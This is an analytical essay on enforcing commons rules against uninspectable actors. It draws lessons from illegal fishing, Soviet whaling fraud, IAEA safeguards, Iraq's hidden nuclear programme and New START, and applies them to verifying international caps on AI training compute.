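# Enforcing binding limits when some actors cannot be inspected: fisheries, arms control and AI compute

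## Rules, cheating and actors who cannot be inspected

Fishing quotas, arms treaties and the proposed caps on AI computing all require each party to hold back on condition that the others do too, and all of them involve some actors whom nobody can inspect. For example, Joo reported in *TAC 286,000t from July this year to June next year* that South Korea sets a yearly total allowable catch for a dozen species, including squid and blue crab, which South Korean boats must stay within. In 2017 and 2018, a largely Chinese fleet that no regional agreement covered and public ship-tracking did not show fished the same squid. *Illuminating Dark Fishing Fleets in North Korea* estimates the likely Chinese catch at about 101,300 tonnes in 2017 and 62,800 in 2018, roughly what Japan and South Korea together took from all their surrounding seas.

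Squid have since become scarce off South Korea. The 2025 catch around Ulleung Island was 141 tons, 1.2% of the 2000 level, according to *Warming seas slash Ulleung's squid catch by 99 percent in 25 years* (Park, 2026). The foreign fleet is not solely responsible, because warmer water has pushed the squid elsewhere. But whatever the cause, a crew that respects its quota and still catches almost nothing has less reason to respect the quota next year.

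A *commons rule*, such as a catch quota or a cap on computing, is a binding limit on the use of something that many actors share and any of them can damage. *Defection* means breaking the rule, or staying outside it, while others follow it. The squid fleet defected in this sense, whether or not any law bound it.

Upholding a commons rule takes three separate jobs. *Monitoring* is gathering information on what actors do, *verification* is judging from that information whether they are keeping the rule, and *enforcement* is acting against those who are not. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the next. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* compared radar images with the positions that ships broadcast, and found that 72 to 76% of the world's mapped industrial fishing between 2017 and 2021 was missing from public tracking. This is a major advance in monitoring,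 but it verifies rather little, because a ship that doesn't broadcast its position may be operating legally, as Le Billon, Ladefoged and Sumaila (2026) point out in *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets*. Inspectors still have to establish what the ship was doing and whether it had a licence, and authorities then have to stop it if it was breaking the rule.

### Three kinds of uninspectable actor

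An actor can be uninspectable in three quite different ways, and the remedy for one does little about the others.

A party may accept the limit but refuse the inspectors, as the Soviet Union did for most of the Cold War. When it agreed with the United States in 1972 to cap missile launchers, each side counted the other's by satellite. Refusal need not be a sign of guilt, because access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets that a rival could use. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, discusses this problem as the transparency-security trade-off. The rule already binds a party that refuses inspectors, so what the others lack is information about whether it complies. Negotiators can define the limit by what can be observed through *national technical means*, which are satellites, seismometers, intelligence and anything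 else that works without the observed state's consent. They can also make refusal a breach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI, adopts from arms control the duty not to interfere with national technical means.

Better information does not help to bind a *non-party*, a state that has not joined the agreement. India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so their 1998 nuclear tests, which the whole world knew about, broke no promise under it. The equivalent in fisheries law is a form of "unregulated" fishing, which, in the definition that Le Billon and colleagues give, includes fishing by stateless vessels, or vessels flying the flag of a non-member state, in an area that a regional fisheries body manages. Giving a non-party a reason to join or penalizing it for staying out can work. The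 penalty usually applies at a *chokepoint*, a narrow stage in supply or sale that the outsider has to pass through, such as a port or a chip factory. For instance, the 84 parties to the Port State Measures Agreement undertake to keep foreign vessels implicated in illegal fishing from using their ports. They don't need the consent of a vessel's own government, because each state controls its own ports.

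A party that admits inspectors may still hide a site from them. Before 1991, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities but missed a weapons programme it was running. In such cases the inspectors have the right to inspect, and a breach is plain once found, but they have to search for it because they don't know where to look. For computing, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests inspecting suspect sites, going through the records of firms that supply data centres, and searching satellite and infrared images, news reports and social media. It also suggests checking known data centres for hidden rooms.

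One actor can move between these categories. In early October 2026, about 190 Chinese boats were fishing illegally near the Northern Limit Line, the de facto sea border between the two Koreas (Jhoo, 2026, *No. of Chinese boats fishing illegally near NLL more than double*). The boats have no name, home port or registration papers, and China has not licensed them. South Korea has the right to arrest them south of the line, but when a seizure begins they often flee north, where its Coast Guard cannot follow.

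### When cheating pays

The simplest account of deterrence compares two amounts of money. Let *g* be the gain from cheating, *p* the chance that the authorities catch and punish the cheater, and *F* the penalty. Cheating pays when

g > p × F

and so deterrence needs a *p* of at least g/F. Suppose a boat gains $200,000 from a season of illegal fishing and faces a fine of $1 million. Then the authorities must catch at least one cheat in five. If they catch one in ten, the expected fine is $100,000 and the boat should go on fishing. If the penalty is zero because nobody has jurisdiction, the right-hand side is zero whatever the value of *p*, and even certain detection deters no one. This is the arithmetic behind the three kinds of actor: a refuser lowers *p*, a non-party sets *F* at zero unless someone finds a lever outside the treaty, and a hidden site has a low *p* of its own however closely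 the inspectors watch the declared ones.

People can easily overestimate *p*, because a fine requires someone to detect the offence, board the vessel and win the case, and the chances multiply. If satellites spot 90% of offenders, patrols board a fifth of those and courts convict half of the boarded, then *p* is 9%. Real figures at sea seem to be about this low. Le Billon and colleagues consider a 5 to 10% detection rate realistic and cite a 2006 study by Sumaila and others, which found that fines would have to be 74 to 173 times higher at that rate to make illegal fishing unprofitable. Even at a 20% detection rate, fines would have to rise 24-fold, and many operators treat them as a running cost.

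South Korea has recently tried to change all three terms. In May 2026 it raised the maximum penalty for illegal Chinese fishing from 300 million won ($217,500) to 1.5 billion won, as The Korea Times' *Korea unveils tougher measures to curb illegal Chinese fishing near NLL* (2026) reported. In August it announced a new enforcement unit on an island near the line, which should raise *p*, and 34 more artificial structures on the fishing grounds, which should lower *g* by making fishing harder. The owner pays the penalty as a deposit to get the boat and crew back. The Coast Guard has demanded the full 1.5 billion won for each of two boats it seized in September, according to Ji's *Lee vows ‘no exceptions’ as Chinese boats face record bonds* (2026).

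A very rough calculation suggests how much this matters. Near the line the Coast Guard seized four boats in all of 2025 and 13 in 2026 up to early October, Jhoo reports, while the autumn counts stood at 240 and 190. If those counts stood for the whole fleet, a boat's chance of seizure rose from under 2% to about 7%. At the maximum deposit the expected penalty would have gone from under $4,000 to about $75,000. That is a twentyfold increase, and it would still not deter the boat in the example above, with its $200,000 to gain. (Boats come and go, so the true chance per boat is probably lower.)

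A fine, *F*, can also deter less than its size implies. Chinese boats left about 4.4 billion won of deposits unpaid over five years (Kim 2026, *Illegal Chinese boats did not even pay 4.4 billion won in deposits*, in Korean). If an owner would rather lose the boat than pay, the penalty is effectively capped at the boat's value, and raising the deposit further adds no deterrence. Asia Economy reported that President Lee Jae Myung complained in December 2025 that crews pool money to pay the fines of those who get caught, and that he wanted fines too high for even ten boats to raise together. Pooling doesn't change the expected fine, but it removes the fear of ruin. If ten boats gain $200,000 each and share a single $1 million fine, each finishes the season $100,000 ahead.

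Lee wrote in November that the tougher regime had been "very effective", and shared a news report that more and more Chinese fishermen were giving up their boats, according to The Korea Herald's *Lee touts new deposit system as effective in curbing illegal fishing* (2026). But the number of boats near the line rose from about 80 in late August to about 190 in early October. Numbers normally rise in autumn, and 190 is still 50 fewer than a year earlier, so the deposits may have helped, though one season's figures are not enough to be sure.

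The condition also assumes that the cheater makes a single calculated decision and cares only about money. Where the same parties meet year after year, losing the others' future cooperation can itself be the penalty. Many fishers also decide whether to obey a rule based on whether they think it is fair. For states, *F* is almost always a lost market, a sanction, or a rival that stops holding back too, rather than a fine.

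### Why the AI proposals limit computing

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's H100 does roughly 10^15 of them a second, and analysts often express a mixed stock of chips as a number of *H100-equivalents*. A data centre is a building that houses such chips, often by the thousand, along with their power supply, their cooling and the network that lets them work on one job. *Training* makes a model by using the chips to process a vast body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its output improves. *Inference* is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is measured in total FLOP.

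Suppose a treaty capped training runs at 10^25 FLOP, and chips on a large run achieved 40% of their top speed. A single H100 would take about 800 years to reach the cap, while ten thousand would take a month. The cap would therefore not affect students or small firms. It would affect the few organisations that can assemble thousands of chips, which requires buildings and a great deal of electricity.

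This physical bulk is the main reason to limit computing rather than data or algorithms, the other ingredients of AI. Those are easy to copy and share, whereas a government can count chips, find them and refuse to sell them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that demand for chips keeps growing, with the computing used in frontier training doubling about every six months over the past decade. It also notes that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

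Another reason to limit compute is that nobody knows how to directly verify a limit on dangerous AI, which is what governments would really like. The Board judges current techniques for studying a model's inner workings inadequate for proving anything reliably to another party. Ideally, an agreement might let a developer proceed once an international body had approved its safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. Understanding of AI safety is too undeveloped for that, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explicitly uses thresholds on training compute as a proxy.

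The size of a training run is an unreliable guide to its danger, because a harmless run can be large and a dangerous one might be small, particularly as developers learn to get more out of each operation. Counting chips doesn't show whether they are being used for training, since the same chips can often do inference too. Enforcing a limit on training therefore requires knowing both where the chips are and what they are computing. The draft superintelligence treaty would have each party bring its chips together in monitored sites, which would also make them easier to switch off if a party kept violating the agreement. Its drafters expect this to be straightforward to check for the largest data centres, since intelligence agencies probably already know where those are. For smaller ones, they would rely more on each country's own efforts, coordinated internationally.

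### Five views and four disputes

People who study such rules hold five broad views about what makes actors comply. Some think a rule's effectiveness depends on inspectors' access to the sites it covers. Others think negotiators should limit only what outsiders can see without permission, and this view has its own formal model of agreements without inspection. A third group would focus less on watching violators and more on closing the ports, markets and supplies they depend on. A fourth group emphasizes fairness and help, and thinks actors mostly follow rules that they consider legitimate and are able to follow; Le Billon and colleagues cite many case studies in which fisheries management works best through collaboration. A fifth group disagrees with all of these views and thinks that only the prospect of punishment binds anyone, and that inspection matters only to the extent that it leads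 to punishment.

Most working regimes combine these views, which differ on four questions, including how much hidden cheating a rule can tolerate. A fish stock may survive some poaching because the damage is roughly proportional to the amount taken. But an arms limit may fail after one *breakout*, in which a party moves from apparent compliance to a decisive violation before the others can respond, and a single forbidden AI training run could be a breakout.

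The other three disputes concern computing. The first is whether a state can prove what its data centres are doing without giving up secrets. If it can't, the case for inspectors is much weaker for AI, however well inspection has worked elsewhere. The second is whether a large computing project could stay hidden, given the power it draws and the specialised parts it has to buy. Relying on satellites and supplier records works only if it couldn't. The third is whether a limit on computing can hold when some states never join. Chipmaking is concentrated in a few firms, which gives the parties leverage over outsiders, but only while those outsiders cannot make or smuggle in enough chips.

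## The case for inspectors on site

The simplest reason to want inspectors is that a party that cheats will also lie about it. An honest whaling fleet and a cheating one both report that they kept to their quotas, so nobody can tell from the reports which one cheated. Proponents argue that where cheating pays, a rule based on self-reports constrains only honest parties, and a party that admits no inspectors has not really accepted a limit. In terms of the deterrence condition, *p* is close to zero and no realistic penalty makes up for it. Some of the firmest statements of this view come from whale biologists. Baker, Steel and colleagues wrote in *Genetic evidence of illegal trade in protected whales* (2010) that the history of commercial whaling gives "little assurance" that states will honour agreements without independent monitoring, with the Soviet Union as their main example.

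### Thirty years of false whaling reports

In December 1946 the Soviet Union and other whaling nations signed the convention that created the International Whaling Commission. The Commission set catch limits, closed some areas and seasons to whaling, protected the rarest species, and banned the killing of nursing mothers and of whales below a minimum length. Governments had to send their catch records to a central bureau of statistics. Each fleet also had to carry an inspector, but the inspector came from the fleet's own country.

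Soviet fleets broke these rules for about thirty years, starting in 1948. Ivashchenko and Clapham (2015), in *What's the catch?*, put the unreported catch at 178,811 whales. In the Antarctic, the Soviet Union reported 185,778 whales and killed at least 338,336 (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell 2011, *Soviet Illegal Whaling*). It reported 2,710 humpbacks there and killed 48,721. Almost 25,000 of those humpbacks died south of Australia and New Zealand between 1959 and 1961, and the population collapsed, forcing both countries' shore whaling stations to close.

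The timing of the first illegal Soviet catches is a small piece of evidence for inspection. Soviet whaling in the Antarctic began in 1946. Norwegians sailed on the factory ship *Slava* for its first two seasons, and Ivashchenko and colleagues date the first illegal catches to the following season.

The motive came from the state production plan. Crews earned a 25% bonus for meeting their target and 60% for beating it by 20%. Planners often set the next year's target at the current year's output and largely ignored what scientists told them about the stocks.

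Falsifying the records was routine clerical work. Crews recorded each whale accurately in their journals, since no outsider would see them. Every day or week, the fleet's inspector and an official called the Engineer of Whaling "cleaned" the data. They deleted protected species or replaced them with legal ones, added half a metre or a metre to whales just under the minimum length, and left out the smallest whales. The recorded catch also had to match the fleet's output, which officials calculated from tables of weight by length, so they sometimes offset the added length by recording big whales as shorter than they were. The fisheries ministry in Moscow probably then combined the fleets' figures so that the total stayed within the quota.

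The same ministry paid both the inspectors and the whalers. In their report for the 1967 season, one fleet's inspectors described their main task as helping the fleet meet its plan and reducing violations, but conceded that the fleet could not have met the plan if it had followed the rules. A 1968 report from another fleet lists 869 illegally caught whales and 91 fines totaling about $3,700, or roughly $4 a whale.

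Other countries were suspicious. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, describe Soviet ships whaling before the season opened and after it closed. Soviet fleets also returned two tags that scientists had fired into humpbacks, and reported finding them in a sperm whale and a fin whale. Three independent scientists assessing the stocks for the Commission found the Soviet figures so erratic that they ignored most of them. But no delegation formally accused the Soviet Union. The convention had no procedure for reporting another country's violations, Norwegian whalers feared that the Soviet Union would walk out, and apparently nobody guessed the scale of the violations.

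Experts could see that the reports were wrong but could not work out the truth, and the Commission made at least one bad decision as a result. Soviet officials had reported undersized female sperm whales as larger males, which led the Commission to think that whalers were killing too many males in the North Pacific. It therefore lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift the hunt towards females, which the fleets had already severely depleted.

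Inspection played no part in revealing the true figures. The rules required fleets to destroy each whale's record, its "passport", once scientists had analysed it, but the biologist Dmitry Tormosov secretly kept more than 57,000 of them. In November 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Yeltsin's adviser Alexey Yablokov disclosed the illegal whaling to 1,500 scientists at a conference. *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, a memoir by the Soviet whale biologist Berzin, calls this a "national confession" in a passage by its editors. Researchers have since rebuilt most of the record from declassified reports and the passports Tormosov kept.

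### What observers changed at sea

In 1972 the Commission finally introduced its International Observer Scheme, which put foreign observers on factory ships and at land stations. In the last Antarctic season before that, three Soviet fleets had killed more than twice their quota of the large baleen whales. Ivashchenko and Clapham report that catches on that scale stopped after the scheme began, though some cheating continued.

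The observers had obvious weaknesses. The Soviet Union and Japan placed observers on each other's ships while Japan was buying Soviet whale meat. A single observer could not watch the deck 24 hours a day. Officers sometimes invited the observer to a cabin for food and a lot of vodka while the crew brought an illegal whale aboard. In one fleet, the crew would kill three minke whales and report two larger ones, and they called the missing animals "green whales".

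Japan's own data provide a before-and-after test. Japanese and Soviet whalers often hunted in the same waters, and neither had any reason to avoid large female sperm whales, which yielded more oil. The secret Soviet records therefore show roughly what an honest Japanese report would have looked like. Clapham and Ivashchenko (2016), in *Stretching the truth*, compared the two countries' data for the Southern Hemisphere, following their earlier study of the North Pacific.

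| Share of female sperm whales at least 11.6 m long | Japanese reports | True Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| North Pacific, 1968–69 | 97.3% of 1,568 | 6.6% of 12,578 |
| Southern Hemisphere, 1960–71 | 98.1% of 5,799 | 2.8% of 5,536 |
| Southern Hemisphere, from 1972, with observers | 9.1% of 1,665 | 4.1% of 4,153 |

In Japanese reports from the Southern Hemisphere before 1972, 88.5% of the females were between 11.6 and 12.0 metres long, which is not credible for any wild population. In August 1969, Japanese fleets in the eastern North Pacific reported that 454 of their 461 females were of legal size. The *Slava*, working the same area that month, found eight of legal size in 250.

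The drop after 1972 leaves little doubt that the earlier figures were false, but it is less clear whether observers caused it. The minimum length also fell to 9.2 metres that year, so whalers no longer gained anything by reporting a ten-metre whale as 11.6 metres. Observers probably contributed to the drop, but these data don't show how much.

Formal access also did not guarantee that observers could see the catch. Ivashchenko and Clapham quote the American official who supervised two observers at Japanese coastal stations from 1976 to 1986. The official complained that the whalers lied about when catches would arrive and sent the observers to stations hundreds of miles away. Although both observers were trained biologists who spoke fluent Japanese, they were lucky to see half of the landings in a season. Supporters of inspection conclude that inspectors need to be independent, numerous and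 able to reach a site without the host's help.

### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the most developed inspection system, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its *safeguards* are checks that states without nuclear weapons aren't turning civilian nuclear material into bombs.

Nuclear inspectors start with what a state declares. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the state must report all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities and the design of each plant that handles it. Inspectors compare each plant with its declared design to learn where material can enter, leave or collect.

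The next step is accounting, which works much like a shop's stocktaking. Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships out 180 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure 517 kg, the missing 3 kg is called "material unaccounted for". A small gap is normal because no measurement is exact and some material sticks in the pipes. Inspectors have to judge whether the gap is too large for these causes to explain. A thief could try to avoid detection by taking so little at a time that each gap looks normal.

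Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. An intact seal means nobody has opened the container since the last inspection, so inspectors don't need to measure its contents again. Cameras record anything that moves. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways a state might try to evade detection, such as tampering with the equipment, falsifying records, replacing real fuel with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant on the day of an inspection.

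Inspectors look for the loss of a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, so they don't have to account for every gram. The agency sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The missing 3 kg above would be well short of the plutonium threshold, but the same loss three years in a row would exceed it.

They also have to find the loss in time. The agency estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb: 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, 1 to 3 weeks for their pure compounds, 1 to 3 months for material in spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that detection time should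 roughly match these figures. Inspectors therefore most often visit the material that can be converted fastest.

However, the time allowed for detection only loosely matches the time a state would need to make a weapon's metal parts. For highly enriched uranium, the goal is to detect the diversion of a significant quantity within one month, according to an IAEA (2025) report. The agency estimates that a state that had prepared everything else could finish the parts in less time than that. It would still have to assemble the weapon, but the other parties would have very little time to respond.

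All this takes many visits. The agency made more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024 (IAEA, 2025).

### Iraq and the limits of a list

Iraq had been a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969, and inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. Iraq had declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store there. After the Gulf War, the IAEA Bulletin (1992) reported that these occupied little more than a quarter of the site. In an oral history recorded by PNNL, an American national laboratory, a former inspector recalled that before the war his colleagues went to only two or three facilities at Tuwaitha, under heavy escort.

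Iraq was working on a bomb in other buildings on the same site and at other sites it had not declared. Davis and Kay estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and had cost $5–10 billion. With one of its plants, Iraq was 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb.

The inspectors' reports had been accurate. The agency had checked the material Iraq declared, and that material was where it should have been. In November 1991, a British minister told Parliament that the reports had shown no significant diversion of the material under safeguards (Hansard, 1991).

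After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to make one or two bombs from the highly enriched uranium that inspectors were checking, according to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program*. Routine inspections were six months apart, so Iraq could have made a lot of progress before anyone noticed if the war had not interrupted the work.

Some simple arithmetic shows why the list of sites matters so much. Suppose a state lists 100 sites, five of them are breaking the rule, and inspectors visit 20 at random. The chance that they miss all five is

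(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32

so they have a 68% chance of catching at least one. That is a high *p* by the standards of fisheries enforcement. With a fresh random draw each year, the chance rises to about 97% over three years. (This assumes that inspectors recognise a violation when they see one.) If only one listed site is in violation, the chance in a single year is 20%.

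Now suppose the five violations are at sites the state never listed. The chance of finding any of them is zero, even if inspectors visit all 100 listed sites every week. A state that intends to cheat can choose where to do it, so more visits to listed sites mostly push the cheating elsewhere. A register of data centres would have the same weakness.

Inspections are useful even if they only push cheating elsewhere. Because the International Atomic Energy Agency was watching Iraq's reactor fuel, Iraq's main route to a bomb was to enrich uranium from scratch, which took most of a decade and billions of dollars. Safeguards on declared sites probably delayed the programme, even though they failed to reveal it.

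In response, the agency began checking whether declarations were complete as well as correct. A review that began in 1993 led to the model *Additional Protocol* of 1997, a supplementary agreement that requires a state to report much more, including its uranium mines, and gives inspectors access to more places. The agency compares the state's reports and the inspectors' findings with other information about the state. If it finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use.

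The IAEA has since argued that with such powers it would have stopped most of the secret work at Tuwaitha. That seems plausible for buildings next to those inspectors were already visiting. But someone has to suspect a separate site first, and the agency's argument also relies on published sources and information from other governments.

The protocol is voluntary, so a state with something to hide can decline it. Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna (2026) told the agency's board that 140 states had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force by June 2026. It also said that the agency cannot give credible assurance that nothing undeclared exists in states without a protocol. The Heritage Foundation's *Controlling the Bomb* is more pessimistic, arguing that Iraq's secret programme came to light only because losing a war forced the country to accept inspections.

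### Two treaties without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it does not provide for routine inspections. A party that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded a secret germ weapons programme. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, and much of it operated under the cover of civilian biotechnology. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States doubted this but had no right to send inspectors, and the Russian government did not admit to the programme until 1992. Perkovich's *No Losers* lists the convention among the arms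 treaties that Russia has broken or not fully complied with.

Supporters of on-site inspection see the record of the Biological Weapons Convention as what happens when a treaty relies on trust. But the comparison with nuclear safeguards is not entirely fair, because biological weapons need little space and mostly ordinary equipment. That is one reason the convention has no inspectors, and inspectors might well have missed a lot.

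New START is a better test because inspections took place under it and then stopped. The treaty took effect in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Satellite images show how many missile silos a country has, but not how many warheads each missile carries. So the treaty allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. On some of them, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads.

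The two governments stopped inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them. In August 2022 Russia formally barred American inspectors and said the United States was obstructing Russian ones, as SpaceWar reported. In February 2023 it suspended the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. It promised to keep to the numerical limits but stopped carrying out the verification provisions, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

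For almost six years, no inspectors checked compliance with the limits, yet both sides seem to have stayed at or near them. This is evidence against the claim that a rule without access doesn't bind at all. But because nobody had counted warheads on site since 2020, the two sides could no longer settle an argument about compliance. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that the warhead limit may have been exceeded "by a small number during portions of 2024". President Trump made a very different accusation, that the treaty was being "grossly violated", as quoted in The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* (2026).

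New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no binding limit replaced it. Russia had offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year, without verification, but the United States never formally replied (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Trump wants a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the two governments agreed to keep talking about one.

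### Honest reasons to refuse

The main objection to this view is that states often refuse inspectors for reasons other than guilt, including the risk that the openness inspections require will weaken their security. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it feared for its biodefence work and its companies' trade secrets. Iran has told the IAEA (2026) that attacks and continuing threats make normal safeguards untenable. If such states will never accept inspectors, insisting on inspectors may mean having no rule at all, when a looser rule might have done some good.

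Those who favour inspectors reply that a guilty state will always have a respectable reason too. The Soviet Union delayed the whaling observers for 17 years. It said at first that a scheme would have no value while some Antarctic whaling nations were outside the convention. Once they had returned, it wanted to wait until governments had ratified an agreement on national quotas, and then to renegotiate the quotas. It also insisted that observers on its ships come from communist countries. None of these objections was absurd, but a secret Soviet report of 1961, which Ivashchenko and Clapham found, had already concluded that 60% of the Soviet Antarctic catch was against the rules and that the fleets would have to give up that whole share if observers came aboard.

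A state's refusal to admit inspectors is stronger evidence of cheating when fewer honest states refuse. Suppose that one state in five is cheating and that 90% of cheats refuse inspectors. If 40% of honest states also refuse, a state that refuses has a 36% chance of being a cheat, which is grounds for suspicion but hardly for sanctions. If inspections revealed so little that only 5% of honest states still refused, the chance would be 82%.

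The better version of the reply therefore focuses on reducing what honest states risk by allowing access. Under New START, the host could cover the warheads before inspectors counted them, so the inspectors learned the number but not the design. Such an arrangement leaves a state few innocent reasons to refuse. If negotiators can't find one, the objection remains strong, and demanding access will keep out some states that would have obeyed the rule.

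## The case for limiting only what can be seen from outside

Negotiators who cannot get inspectors in can instead limit only what outsiders can already see. A battleship takes years to build in an open dockyard, and a missile silo shows up on satellite images. Spies and satellites can count both without anyone's permission, so a state that would never admit foreign inspectors can still accept a limit on them. Supporters prefer a narrow rule that everyone can check to a broad one that needs access nobody will grant. But such a rule does not cover the many dangerous things that are small or easily disguised.

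Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, give the most careful account of when such limits work. They start from the fact that rivals rarely cut back together, even though doing so could often keep the same balance of power for less money. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016. Fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, can't be the whole reason, because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could let its rival inspect it. There must also be some danger in letting a rival inspect.

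### Closed deals

Their model has two states, A and B, and A worries that B might arm in secret. Each period they divide something in dispute, such as territory or influence, with a total value of 1. A either offers B a share or takes a costly action, which could be an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up. If B accepts the offer, it then decides whether to invest in arms. If the investment succeeds, both states learn that B is stronger, and A has to offer it more from then on. If it fails, B can try again.

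In a deal, B agrees not to arm and A rewards it with a larger share. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends and both go back to behaving as they would without one. In a *closed deal*, A relies on what it can find out by itself. In an *open deal*, B also lets A in, for example by admitting inspectors. A closed deal can hold if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

where:

- *k* is what one period of secret arming costs B.
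- λ (lambda) is the chance that a period of arming succeeds.
- *W* is what B can expect from a conflict once it has the new arms, and *V* is what B gets if the deal collapses before then. *W* − *V* is therefore the prize for cheating.
- τ (tau) is the chance that A notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- *S* is the surplus, meaning everything the two states save by having a deal instead of racing or fighting.
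- δ (delta), a number below 1, is the weight both states give to a payoff one period away.

The condition comes from comparing B's options. A can afford to give B at most *V* + *S*, because if it gave any more it would do better without the deal. B receives that by complying. If B arms instead, it pays *k* and gets *W* with probability λ. If the attempt fails, B gets *V* when A notices and still has *V* + *S* when A doesn't. Complying is at least as good for B when

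δ(V + S) ≥ −k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)(τV + (1 − τ)(V + S))]

and collecting the terms in *S* on the left gives the closed-deal condition. It resembles the deterrence condition for a poacher, except that B pays no fine. What it stands to lose is its share of the savings.

Suppose δ = 0.9, S = 2, k = 0.1 and W − V = 5. If secret arming has a 10% chance of succeeding each period, the right-hand side is 0.35 and the left-hand side is 0.18 + 1.62τ. The deal holds if A detects about 10% of attempts per period. If arming has a 30% chance of succeeding, the right-hand side rises to 1.25, the left-hand side becomes 0.54 + 1.26τ, and A must detect about 56%. So when B can arm three times as fast, A's intelligence has to be more than five times as good. (These figures hold the other terms fixed for illustration. In the full model, *S* and *V* would change with λ as well.)

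Negotiators can also make the prize smaller. If W − V falls from 5 to 3 while λ stays at 30%, detecting about 13% of attempts is enough. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban. A few hidden bombs matter much less when the other side has a hundred than when it has none.

### Why opening up can make a deal impossible

When A's own intelligence is too poor for a closed deal, the obvious remedy is to send inspectors. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors could learn only whether B was arming, some level of access short of perfect detection would support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

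The trouble is that inspectors looking for banned weapons at a military base also learn how to attack the base. In the model, the transparency-security trade-off means that A may do better in a war once B has opened up. An open deal therefore has to deter secret cheating, as a closed deal does, and also satisfy

1 + δW_A − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

*W_A* is what A could expect from starting a conflict while B was open to inspection. The right-hand side is the total value of everything in dispute, now and in the future. The left-hand side adds what A could get by exploiting its new knowledge to what B could get by throwing the inspectors out and arming. (The 1 is the current period's value, which they have already divided.) If the left-hand side is larger, no way of sharing the total will keep both states in the deal.

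With δ = 0.9, the total is 10. If λ stays at 30% and *k* at 0.1, and *W* is 8 and *V* is 3, then *W_A* can be at most about 5.6. If A could expect 5 from fighting a B that allowed no inspections, inspections can raise that by at most about 12% before A would be better off attacking than keeping its word. B will refuse access that would raise it further, even if B has no intention of arming.

The severity of the trade-off depends mainly on what else is at the inspected site. A ban on producing fissile material, the explosive core of a bomb, requires inspections at a few large plants. A ban on turning that material into weapons might require inspections at many military bases, because the work is quick, needs little space and looks like ordinary explosives testing.

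The United States and the Soviet Union eased the trade-off in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of mobile missiles that satellites could not reliably track. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place. Officials later mocked this proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal plant, and the CIA wanted to drop on-site inspections altogether. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, whose first stages were identical. According to the online appendix by Coe and Vaynman, American engineers solved this problem with an X-ray sensor at the factory gate that measured the second stage through the closed canister. This distinguished the missiles without revealing how the SS-25 worked.

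### Iraq after the Gulf War

No such solution emerged in Iraq. After the 1991 war, UN inspectors had to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The United States could not confirm this from outside the country. Iraq had hidden its nuclear programme before the war, and it hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. To be certain that Iraq had disarmed, inspectors would have needed to search the presidential palaces and question the Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes.

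But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the Special Security Office also protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time. Coe and Vaynman, drawing heavily on the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites tied to Saddam's security.

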